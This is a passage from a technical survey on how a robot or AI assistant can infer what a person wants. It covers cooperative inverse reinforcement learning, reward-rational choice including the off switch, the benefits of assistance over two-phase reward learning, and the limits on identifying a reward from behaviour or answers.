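As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, these solutions describe the best a person and a robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. Computing them means treating both players as programmable, which the researchers call "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the results might still help to train people to be better teachers.

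Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two buttons. Alice could press the blue button to ask for a blue object and the red button for a red one. The opposite code would work just as well if she and the robot both used it, but if they used different codes, the robot would bring the wrong object every time. People tend to settle on the obvious convention without discussing it, and Fisac and colleagues think robots will have to account for this.

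The pair can also get stuck without any code. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a demonstration in which Alice has two equally good routes. She could use her choice to tell the robot how she feels about a kind of ground it will meet only later. But if the robot ignores which route she takes, she has no reason to choose carefully, and if she chooses at random, it has no reason to pay attention. Each is making the best response to the other, but the robot never learns what she wants.

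More expressive codes make misunderstandings more serious. If Alice has a keyboard, she could solve the game by typing out her whole reward function and letting the robot do everything else. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell called such solutions extremely informative but brittle, because with many codes a small mismatch could lead the robot to minimise her reward. Ordinary behaviour carries less information but is much more robust. A robot that learns from it need only assume that people do roughly what they want and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The kitchen examples are somewhere in between, because tomatoes are both a signal and an ingredient, and a robot that misses the signal can still use the ingredient. Hadfield-Menell regards CIRL mainly as a tool for analysis. If even the best pair of policies would leave the robot ignorant of something important, better teaching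 can't solve the problem, and the robot needs more interaction before anyone relies on it.

The two sides could also work out a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a person and an assistant who play a short game repeatedly, each with their own learning method. The person's method keeps to one policy for long stretches so that the assistant can catch up. In the long run, their average reward is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in general, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly with the help of random choices. This is progress on coordination, but the assistant sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in a CIRL game, and the guarantee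 holds only if the person also follows the prescribed method.

The game also assumes that Alice knows θ from the start, which she may not. In an example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a person has never tried tea or coffee and would like only one of them. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and making a drink herself takes 0.1 off its value. A robot that watches her first choice and then copies it every day gives her an average of 0.5 a day, because her first choice was a guess. Without the robot, she would soon find out what she liked and get 0.9 a day. The best robot makes her a drink on the first day so that she can find out what she likes, then lets her make her own on the second so that it can learn her preference from her choice. From the third day on, it brings her the right drink and she gets 1 a day.

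## How watching, asking and cooperating are formally related

A single formula can describe the evidence a robot gets from watching and from asking. Learning from that evidence before acting is a restricted form of assistance, and this restriction is the main formal difference between the approaches. In the tea-or-coffee example, the best robot serves Alice on the first day, watches her on the second and serves her again from the third day on. A robot that had to finish learning before it started helping could not follow that plan.

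### One formula for every act

The Boltzmann rule can only compare options that have a reward. A route across the kitchen has one, but it is less clear what reward to give a shove, a sentence or the press of an off switch. Jeon and colleagues solve this by translating each option into something the robot might do. Their *grounding function* ψ maps an option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, and the option is worth whatever that behaviour is worth:

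$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

They call any act that fits this formula a *reward-rational choice*. To interpret a new kind of act, a designer has to work out what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour.

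For a comparison, a demonstration, a correction and the off switch, the formula becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\xi_1 \mid \theta) &= \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_2))}\\[4pt]
P(\xi_D \mid \theta) &= \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi\in\Xi}\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi))}\\[4pt]
P(\Delta q \mid \theta) &= \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q))}{\sum_{\Delta q'}\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q'))}\\[4pt]
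P(\text{off} \mid \theta) &= \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_{\text{stop}}))}{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_{\text{stop}})) + \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi_R))}
\end{aligned}$$

In a comparison, Alice's options are the two trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ that the robot has shown her. In a demonstration, her options are the set Ξ of all trajectories she could have shown the robot. In a correction, she pushes the robot by an amount Δq while it follows a trajectory ξ_R. Her options are all the pushes she could have given, and A⁻¹ spreads a push along the trajectory so that the path bends smoothly through the new point but keeps its start and end. With the off switch, she can press it or do nothing. If she presses it, the robot stays where it is for the remaining time, which gives the trajectory ξ_stop.

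Use of the off switch can be as informative as any other choice between two options. Suppose the robot is about to cross Alice's rug to fetch something worth 3 to her, and it assigns equal probability to the crossing doing a harm of 1 or a harm of 5. Carrying on is then worth either 2 or −2 to her, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off with probability 0.12 if the harm were 1 and 0.88 if it were 5. If she switches it off, the robot's belief that the harm is 5 rises from 0.50 to 0.88, the same increase as in its belief about tea when she picked one cup.

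Jeon and colleagues also compare these acts on a small grid with a rug. The robot doesn't know how the person feels about it going on the rug, about dirt on the rug or about reaching the goal. In this example they treat the person as perfectly reliable, so each act rules out every reward under which another option would have been better.

| What the person does | What it rules out | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
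| Prefers a route round the rug to one across it | That she likes the robot on the rug | Both routes reach the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal |
| Demonstrates a route round the rug | That she likes the robot on the rug, likes dirt on it or dislikes the goal | She could have crossed the rug, grazed its edge or stopped short of the goal |
| Pushes the robot off the rug | That she likes the robot on the rug or likes dirt on it | Every corrected route still ends at the goal |
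| Switches the robot off | That finishing the trip is better than stopping where it is | Her only alternative was to let it finish |

The last row follows from the formula. If the person presses the switch when the robot is about to step on the rug, the robot can't tell from that one press whether they strongly dislike it stepping there or hardly care about the goal.

The formula also applies to sentences. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could literally obey by never moving. But a speaker who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. A robot that considers what else the speaker could have said will therefore conclude that she wants it to go somewhere.

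To fit some kinds of evidence into their framework, Jeon and colleagues had to modify earlier methods for learning from the off switch, rewards and punishments, and the state of a room. Their formula for the unbroken vase, for example, is close but not equivalent to the one Shah and colleagues used. For punishment, Jeon and colleagues cite studies which found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. They therefore treat a punishment as the person choosing the trajectory she expected over the one she saw.

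Since every kind of act now gives a probability for each θ, a robot can combine acts by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate rewards. A hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of them, but some of the rest led to bad behaviour in two new scenes. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate gave the right behaviour in all four scenes. The researchers picked the feedback themselves, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

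Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the acts are independent once θ is known, which ignores the evidence in Alice's choice of what kind of feedback to give. If she could have nudged the robot or spoken to it, but switched it off instead, she probably thought that a small correction wouldn't be enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice* and apply the Boltzmann rule to it as well, with the kinds of feedback as the options. NeurIPS reviewers initially wondered whether their paper was much more than a literature review with a unifying theory, but after discussion concluded that the theory helped in comparing existing methods and that meta-choice was a new and useful idea.

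### Options nobody sees

Within this formula, watching and asking differ only in the options, the grounding and how reliable the person is. The options are the weak point of watching, because the robot has to guess them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging, though the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

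If she had done something that was not on the robot's list of options, the robot would have detected that the list was wrong and could have fallen back on some safe behaviour. Because her choice is on the list, the robot gets no such warning.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the robot's list of those options, on grids with patches of lava. The median regret was zero for every kind, because the robot's belief usually didn't shift enough to change its behaviour. When the best option was on both lists, a robot that assumed too few options tended to become overconfident, and one that assumed too many tended to become underconfident. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, the gains and losses from these two mistakes cancel out on average.

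The worst results came when the best option was only on the robot's list and each list also had options the other lacked. Regret could then be ten times as high as the worst regret from milder mismatches. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst one on the robot's list under her true reward, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

Even a natural assumption about which options a person considered can mislead the robot. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end", and all of these routes crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it learned a badly wrong reward. Asking the person to compare two options largely avoids this problem because the robot supplies both.

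### Learning first and acting afterwards

The formula covers what a robot can learn from an act, but not when the robot should learn and when it should help. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) addresses this question. Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. A system that helps people needs to work out what they want and then do it. Reward learning splits these jobs between two modules, with the first passing its conclusions to the second, while assistance uses a single module for both.

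To make this precise, let V_θ(π) be the total discounted reward of a policy π if the true parameters are θ. In *reward learning*, the person makes k choices with known probabilities P(c | θ), and a rule f turns these choices into a policy for the robot. In *active reward learning*, the robot puts a question q to her before each choice, and she answers with probability P(c | q, θ). A solution then has two parts, a rule g for picking each question in light of the earlier answers, and the rule f for turning all the answers into a policy:

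$$\max_{g,\,f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[V_\theta\big(f(q_1, c_1, \ldots, q_k, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

In an *assistance problem*, the person and the robot act in the same world. Only the person knows θ, and the designer specifies in advance how her behaviour depends on it. The robot must maximise her reward, so it must solve a POMDP in which θ is hidden. The problem is *communicative* if questions and answers leave the world unchanged and the person only answers questions. It has *two phases* if the robot first only communicates, and then acts without any further information about θ.

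A two-phase communicative assistance problem is equivalent to active reward learning. Suppose Alice's robot will ask her ten questions and then work alone for a year. To turn this into an assistance problem, the designer adds a step counter to the state. For the first ten steps, the kitchen doesn't change and there is no reward. The robot can only ask questions, and Alice answers them with the same probabilities as before. From the eleventh step on, she does nothing and the robot acts as usual. Any pair of rules g and f is now one policy in the assistance problem. Its total reward is the original total multiplied by γ¹⁰, because every reward arrives ten steps later. This factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which one is best.

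The translation in the other direction splits the robot's policy where the first phase ends. The part before the split is a rule for asking questions. The part after it is a rule for turning the answers into behaviour, because the robot learns nothing more about θ. Alice is silent by then, and the robot doesn't observe the rewards. If she could still reveal something after the split, the robot might respond to it, and no rule based only on the first k answers could reproduce that response.

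Inverse reinforcement learning also fits into the cooperative game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an *apprenticeship* game in which the person and the robot take turns during a learning phase and the robot then works alone. The paperclips-and-staples game is an example, although it isn't purely communicative because the items Alice makes count towards the total. Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response in the learning phase if the person acts as if nobody were watching. Some algorithms assume the person follows a fixed policy that is optimal, and others assume one that is Boltzmann-rational.

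### The pie and the house paint

Shah's main example of what the two phases rule out is a robot that has to bake Alice a pie but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. All three pies have the same crust, so the obvious plan is to make the crust, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. Reward learning can't represent this plan because the question comes between two physical actions.

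Suppose it is five o'clock and she will be home at six. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie is worth 1 to her at seven o'clock and 0.8 at eight, and the wrong pie is worth nothing.

| Plan | Ready at | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the filling and make the whole pie now | 7 | 0.33 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then make the whole pie | 8 | 0.80 |
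| Make the crust, ask her, then finish the pie | 7 | 1.00 |

A two-phase robot can only follow one of the first two plans.

The two phases also force a robot to ask its questions too early. Shah imagines a newly switched-on household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks when she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All these questions are about her reward, but the robot will probably never need the last answer. A robot that plans its questions and actions together can postpone a question until it seems likely to need the answer.

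Choosing questions by the expected value of information would solve part of this problem, since a robot with a good estimate of the chance of an invasion would see almost no value in asking about one. But a two-phase robot would still have to ask about the paint now or never. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that she will want the house painted, that the robot's not knowing her favourite colour would then reduce her utility by 1, and that answering a question reduces it by 0.1. Asking now reduces her utility by 0.1, and never asking reduces it by 0.05 on average. Waiting to ask until she decides to paint reduces it by only 0.005 on average. With hundreds of such possibilities, these differences add up.

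In Shah's third example, the robot asks no questions. It is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake from start to finish and help the next time, whereas an assistant can learn from the first half of her work and help with the second half, if it knows enough about kitchens and people to be confident about what she is doing.

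### Why taking turns is not enough

A robot that alternated between the two modules, learning what it could, acting for a while, and then learning more, would not get the same benefits. It would revise its beliefs when new evidence arrived, but its plans would not account for evidence it had yet to receive.

Suppose the robot could also make a custard tart, which needs a different crust and would be worth 0.5 to Alice at seven o'clock whatever her favourite pie is. At five o'clock, the acting module treats its current belief as final. A guessed pie is worth 0.33 on average and the tart is worth 0.5, so the robot starts on the tart. At six, Alice comes home and says "cherry". The robot now has the wrong crust, and its best option is to start again and serve the pie at eight, for 0.8. A robot that expected to ask her at six would have made the pie crust and earned 1. Both robots ask the same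 question at the same time and get the same answer, but the alternating robot does worse because it didn't plan for the answer.

Likewise, the learning module can't determine which questions will matter without predicting what the acting module is likely to do. A designer could have each module predict the other's actions and plan accordingly, but the robot would then be solving an assistance problem.

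*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives some experimental support for inferring preferences while helping, rather than beforehand. In its simulations, an assistant that advised a decision-maker while inferring her reward significantly outperformed systems that first elicited a reward function and then took over the decisions. One version of the assistant only made recommendations, while a hybrid version could also act for her, which somewhat reduced her control.

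Shah's argument is limited in two ways. Shah compares robots that have found the best solution to each problem and doesn't consider how anyone would compute those solutions. The argument is also about how a system behaves once people are using it, not how developers train it. Shah points out that developers could use comparisons or demonstrations to train a system that then behaves like an assistant. Training a chatbot by RLHF therefore doesn't prevent it from starting a job, stopping to ask a question and continuing based on the answer.

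### Part of the environment or a player

Shah's assistance problem treats Alice's policy as a known feature of the world, like the time it takes to bake a crust. Shah credits this idea to earlier work by Fern and colleagues, whose fullest account is the paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They define a *hidden-goal* Markov decision process as

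$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G\rangle$$

S is the set of states and G is the set of goals the person might have, such as dishes to cook. A and A′ are the actions open to her and to the assistant, T gives the probability of each next state, and R is the reward. I_S and I_G are the probabilities of each starting state and goal. She and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except her goal. The definition also includes her policy π, which gives the probability of each of her actions based only on the current state and her goal, and "need not be optimal in any sense".

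This freedom is useful because designers can fit π to what real people do. Fern and colleagues first assume that the person is probably close to rational, then update that assumption as they observe her. In tests with real people, their assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do in two simple computer games and in finding folders on a computer.

Treating the person as part of the environment doesn't make planning easy in general, even though only her goal is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general. Ordinary POMDPs become easier, under standard complexity assumptions, when the outcome of every action is predictable. The assistant's problem does not, because the person's behavior can still be random. In the hardest cases, however, her actions reveal practically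 nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, which is unlikely in real tasks.

Fern and colleagues therefore also study a simpler problem, in which the assistant earns a bonus of 1 whenever it offers help that suits the person's next action, and unsuitable offers do no harm. They prove that, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, one that looks only one step ahead loses on average no more than the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. With eight equally likely goals, it misses at most three bonuses on average, however long the task lasts.

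The model also assumes that the person has no memory, although Fern and colleagues say it could be extended. A person who is still learning about the world would be harder to model. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a project in which the robot had to track what the person believed, given everything she had seen, which made the hidden information much larger than in CIRL.

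CIRL treats the person as a player, so her policy is part of the solution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the robot's belief after an action depends on the person's whole policy, because the robot has to know what she would have done if she had wanted something else. In the office-supplies game, θ is the value of a paperclip. When the robot sees Alice make two staples, its average estimate of θ is 0.25 if she acts as an expert and 0.22 if she follows the best cooperative policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention a policy under which she makes two staples only if θ is below one third, which gives an average of 0.17.

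A designer who treats Alice as part of the environment fixes one of these interpretations in advance. An interpretation based on data about real people may be accurate at first, but it can go out of date as they get used to the robot and start to teach it. In CIRL, Alice's policy and the robot's interpretation adjust to each other. This gives her a reason to teach, but the robot may then expect better teaching than she provides.

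Both sides can also learn from experience, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Its guarantee of about 63 per cent of the best possible reward holds for any assistant whose learning method does as well, in the long run, as the best fixed choice. The total shortfall from that 63 per cent after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving that average takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

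Researchers use the names of these models loosely. *AssistanceZero* treats "hidden-goal MDP" and "CIRL" as two earlier names for assistance games, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard Fern's hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL. In his 2021 AXRP interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a formal version of a class of assistance games that includes the off-switch game and *inverse reward design*, in which a robot treats a hand-written objective as evidence of what its author wanted.

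The table follows Hadfield-Menell in using "assistance problem" only when the designer has fixed the person's policy. A player in a CIRL game could follow any such policy, but the game's solution may give her a different one.

| Framework | Special case of | What makes it special |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learning from recorded behaviour, including inverse reinforcement learning | Active reward learning | The robot doesn't choose the questions |
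| Active reward learning | Assistance problems | All communication comes first and leaves the world unchanged |
| Hidden-goal model | Assistance problems | θ is a goal, and the person responds only to that goal and the current state |
| Assistance problems | CIRL games | The designer fixes the person's policy and solves only for the robot's |
| Off-switch game | CIRL games | The person can only let the robot act or switch it off |
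| Inverse reward design | CIRL games | The person's only act is to write down an objective |

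## Whether the evidence can settle what a person wants

More evidence usually reduces a robot's uncertainty about what Alice wants, but some uncertainty could remain no matter how much evidence it gets. A reward is *identifiable* from a kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind would rule out every other reward. If a person's answers identified their reward and their behaviour didn't, that would be a strong argument for asking questions, however easy it is to observe behaviour.

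Behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. Ng and Russell showed that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever Alice does. Less obviously, quite different rewards can also give her the same reasons for every choice.

### Two explanations for a cup of tea

Suppose Alice comes home to a flat with a jug of water in the hall and a kettle in the kitchen. There are three states: she is in the hall, she is in the kitchen, or she has had her drink and the episode is over. The discount factor is 0.9.

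| State | Action | True reward | Alternative reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | Walk to the kitchen | −1 | 8 |
| Hall | Drink water | 5 | 5 |
| Kitchen | Make tea | 10 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Walk back to the hall | −1 | −11 |

From the hall, tea is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 to her and water is worth 5, so she makes tea. Under the alternative reward, she gets 8 for going into the kitchen and nothing for the tea, again a total of 8. She can't gain by going in and out, because leaving has a reward of −11. Once she is in the kitchen, making tea beats walking back by 3.8 under either reward. So we can't tell from her behaviour in this flat whether she likes tea or likes entering kitchens.

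The alternative comes from *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), with zero for the final state, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. Here Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The added terms cancel along any trajectory, except for the one that belongs to the starting state. Every plan from a given state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best.

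*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that, under the model, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour produce the same data, so no algorithm can distinguish them by analysing that data.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which rewards different kinds of evidence fail to distinguish. It ranks one source of evidence above another if the first distinguishes every pair of rewards that the second does, plus some pairs that the second doesn't. The results assume unlimited data and a person who follows the assumed rule, with a known β where the rule has one.

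| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, and rewards for events that can't be reached | Yes |
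| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward, and in some environments almost everything except the order | Not always |

If Alice is perfectly rational, she always makes tea, and the robot learns that going for tea is worth more to her than drinking water, but not how much more. It can rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere only by assuming that she would sometimes take each optimal action. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she drinks the water about 5 per cent of the time. From those odds of 20 to 1, the robot can infer that going for tea is worth 3 more to her than drinking water, but not whether she enjoys the tea or the kitchen.

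Asking her to compare complete trips from the hall doesn't help, since they are worth 8 and 5 under both rewards. But the robot could ask whether she would rather make tea or do nothing if she were already in the kitchen. Under the true reward she would nearly always choose tea, and under the alternative she would be indifferent. An advantage of asking is that a question can isolate one part of a trip that the robot would otherwise see only in combination with the others.

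A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Suppose the kettle works only 70 per cent of the time, and the robot must choose between trying it and serving water. If tea is worth 8, water 5 and nothing 0, trying the kettle is worth 5.6, so the robot should try it. If tea is worth only 6, trying is worth 4.2, so the robot should serve water. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks tea above water above nothing in both cases, so the robot can't use her comparisons to tell them apart. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so how often she gets the comparison wrong reveals the size of the gap.

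Relying on this would be risky, because the robot would have to ask the same question many times and her mistakes would have to follow the Boltzmann rule precisely. It is safer to ask whether she would prefer water for certain or a 70 per cent chance of tea. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such gambles determine everything about the reward except its scale, rewards for events that can't be reached, and the same limited form of potential shaping that comparisons of whole trajectories leave open.

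Developers of language models face a similar problem, because in RLHF people usually compare answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two people could make identical comparisons on both prompts but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a trained model significantly worse than the best one available.

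### The locked kitchen

An ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same behaviour. The last column of the table shows that this is true of most sources as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

Suppose, though, that the robot fetches Alice's drinks and has learned the alternative reward, which it stores as one number for each action in each state. The kitchen door is now locked, so a robot that tries to walk to the kitchen stays in the hall. It should bring her water, which is worth 5. But the learned reward gives it 8 for each attempt to enter the kitchen, and it can always try again, so it walks into the door forever. Under Alice's true reward that behavior is worth −10, so the regret is 15.

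Storing a separate reward for each outcome of an action wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot has never seen an attempt to enter the kitchen end in the hall and has no evidence about what that outcome is worth. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for evidence from any of the standard models of behaviour. Whatever values we choose for the actions whose results differ in the new environment, some reward that fits the evidence assigns them those values there. This matters a great deal for inverse reinforcement learning, since Russell's main argument for inferring a reward was that it would transfer better than a copied policy.

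The environment also limits what teaching and asking can reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that feedback can reveal a reward only to the extent that the trajectories possible in an environment differ in their features. If no route in Alice's flat avoids the rug, comparing routes won't show how much she minds crossing it.

### Choosing what to watch

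A robot can reduce the ambiguity without asking anything if it can change the tasks it watches the person do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward in each task into the person's own reward θ, which is the same in every task, and a task reward that the robot knows. For a driver, θ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and other cars, while the task reward is for parking. The person always acts optimally for the sum of the two.

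Suppose the robot sets the tasks. In each state, Alice can stay where she is or move to a reference state whose reward counts as zero. The robot adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays, her own reward plus the bonus must be at least zero, and if she leaves, it can be at most zero. The robot then adjusts the bonus and watches again, halving the range of possible rewards each time. It can find the reward of every state to within ε after

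$$O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$$

demonstrations, however many states there are. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations leave a range about 0.002 wide.

This is the same search that the robot used when it asked Alice about her rug. Instead of asking whether a five-metre detour was worth it, the robot could move the furniture so that going round took five metres, and see which way she walked. Amin and Singh had shown in an earlier paper that changing the environment, even with no bonuses, is enough to learn a person's rewards except for a constant added to the reward of every state. That constant never affects the person's choices in their setting.

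The bound understates how much observation is needed. Each "demonstration" reveals what Alice would do from every starting state, so a real person would have to make many choices to provide one. The bound also assumes that Alice chooses perfectly.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the robot doesn't choose. It proposes a policy for each one, and Alice shows it a better policy only if its proposal would lose her more than ε. The robot keeps a region of possible values for θ and acts on the centre of it. Each correction rules out everything on one side of the centre. With d unknown parameters, the robot makes at most

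$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon} = O\Big(d^2\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

mistakes. For ten parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. They also prove that some sequence of tasks will force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The robot may never identify θ, because if every task is the same, it can copy her first demonstration and never make another mistake. And when she objects to a proposal, she is in effect answering a question about whether it is good enough.

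Designers can rarely set any task they like. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that can choose only from a fixed list of environments. Earlier research had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity about the reward. The paper's algorithm first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Its worst error across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. In an environment outside the list, some further error may remain however many demonstrations the robot sees, because nothing on the list reveals the relevant part of the reward.

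In one experiment, a robot chose from 100 mazes and watched a simulated expert move through them. A version of the method without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Even these impossible tasks were informative, because the expert wandered at random, which showed that the squares other than the goals were all worth the same. The mazes were small, and the robot knew exactly how reliable the expert was.

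A learner that can choose what to watch therefore gets much of the benefit of choosing what to ask. Cooperation doesn't automatically provide this benefit. Amin and colleagues point out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) considers a single environment, so the ambiguity remains there too.

### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the robot knows how Alice's wishes lead to her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They call the link a *planner*, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy and contains all of Alice's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π, and many pairs satisfy this equation.

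| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly rational | R | She likes tea and usually gets it |
| The same planner reversed | −R | She hates tea and usually fails to avoid it |
| Indifferent: the same policy for any reward | 0 | She wants nothing and makes tea anyway |
| Greedy: the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, including her mistakes |

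Every reward fits her behavior when paired with some planner. A robot that settled on the second row would try to keep tea away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, there is a reward it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because they already assume that the robot knows what she would do in every situation.

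When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But adding a few lines to a program for her policy is enough to produce the third or fourth row of the table, so those explanations are about as simple as any can be. Reversing the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so −R is about as simple as R.

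They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify how irrational she is in each situation, and her policy alone does not contain that information. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to specify how strong it was and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about what counts as rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a cleverer theory of human error might turn out to be short, although the problem of the minus signs would remain.

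Their appendix gives an example in which the reversal is plausible. A woman with a strong hand at poker decides to call. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These two rewards are opposites. Seeing how she reached her decision could show which one she has, but only if the observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about her opponent.

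### Whether answers escape

The obvious solution is to ask her. But answering is something she does, so her answers are part of her policy. The reversed planner would then describe someone who reliably names the option she likes less. The Boltzmann rule has the same problem, since it uses only the product of reliability and reward:

$$\exp(\beta\, r) = \exp\big((-\beta)(-r)\big)$$

In the tea-or-coffee example, Alice's favourite drink was worth 2 and β was 1. If her favourite were worth −2 and β were −1, the formula would predict the same choices and answers. Her answers therefore can't show that β is positive, so a designer has to assume it. Doubling β and halving every reward would also leave these predictions unchanged.

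Armstrong made this point about people's answers in a blog post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* He argued that a system needs a theory of how human minds work to translate what people say into what they value, and that it can't learn how to do this merely by observing them. Rohin Shah had argued that a well-motivated system could ask people what they prefer and, if their answers depended on the wording, ask how they would like to be asked. Shah replied to the post that a human could help even an alien by first learning how its mind worked, and being very careful until then. Armstrong doubted that this would be possible if the alien were strange enough.

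Shah's position seems more practical for human users, since designers already know a great deal about human minds. But it relies on that knowledge, so it doesn't refute the theorem.

Answers can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same record of a person but in which different actions are best for her. Any method that uses only the record must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. A question can show which world she is in if her answer would differ between them and the system knows how to interpret it.

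Some questions about what a person wants may have no answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who can't rank two options, such as a job near her parents and a better one abroad. If a system forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the change as an error, although she is perfectly rational.

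### Deciding when to trust someone

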